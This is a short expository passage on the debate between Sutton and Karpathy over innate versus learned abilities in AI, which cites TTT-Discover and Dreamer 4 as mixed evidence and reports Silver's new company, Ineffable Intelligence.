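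Sutton and Karpathy disagree partly about which animal abilities count. Sutton is thinking of what a squirrel learns after birth, while Karpathy is thinking of the innate abilities that let it learn so quickly. Raj's rough estimate of 400 million bits for a human-like learner suggests that these innate abilities are too complex to find by chance, which favours Karpathy. The estimate has no bearing on whether text is the best source for them.

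The evidence since then is mixed. TTT-Discover and Dreamer 4 both improve by trial and error, much as Silver and Sutton had in mind, but TTT-Discover starts with a pretrained language model and Dreamer 4 with recordings of play. So far no published system has come close to the generality of a language model by learning only from its own experience. Silver is betting that one will. According to *Era of Experience* (2026), he has left DeepMind to start a company, Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised about a billion dollars in its first investment.
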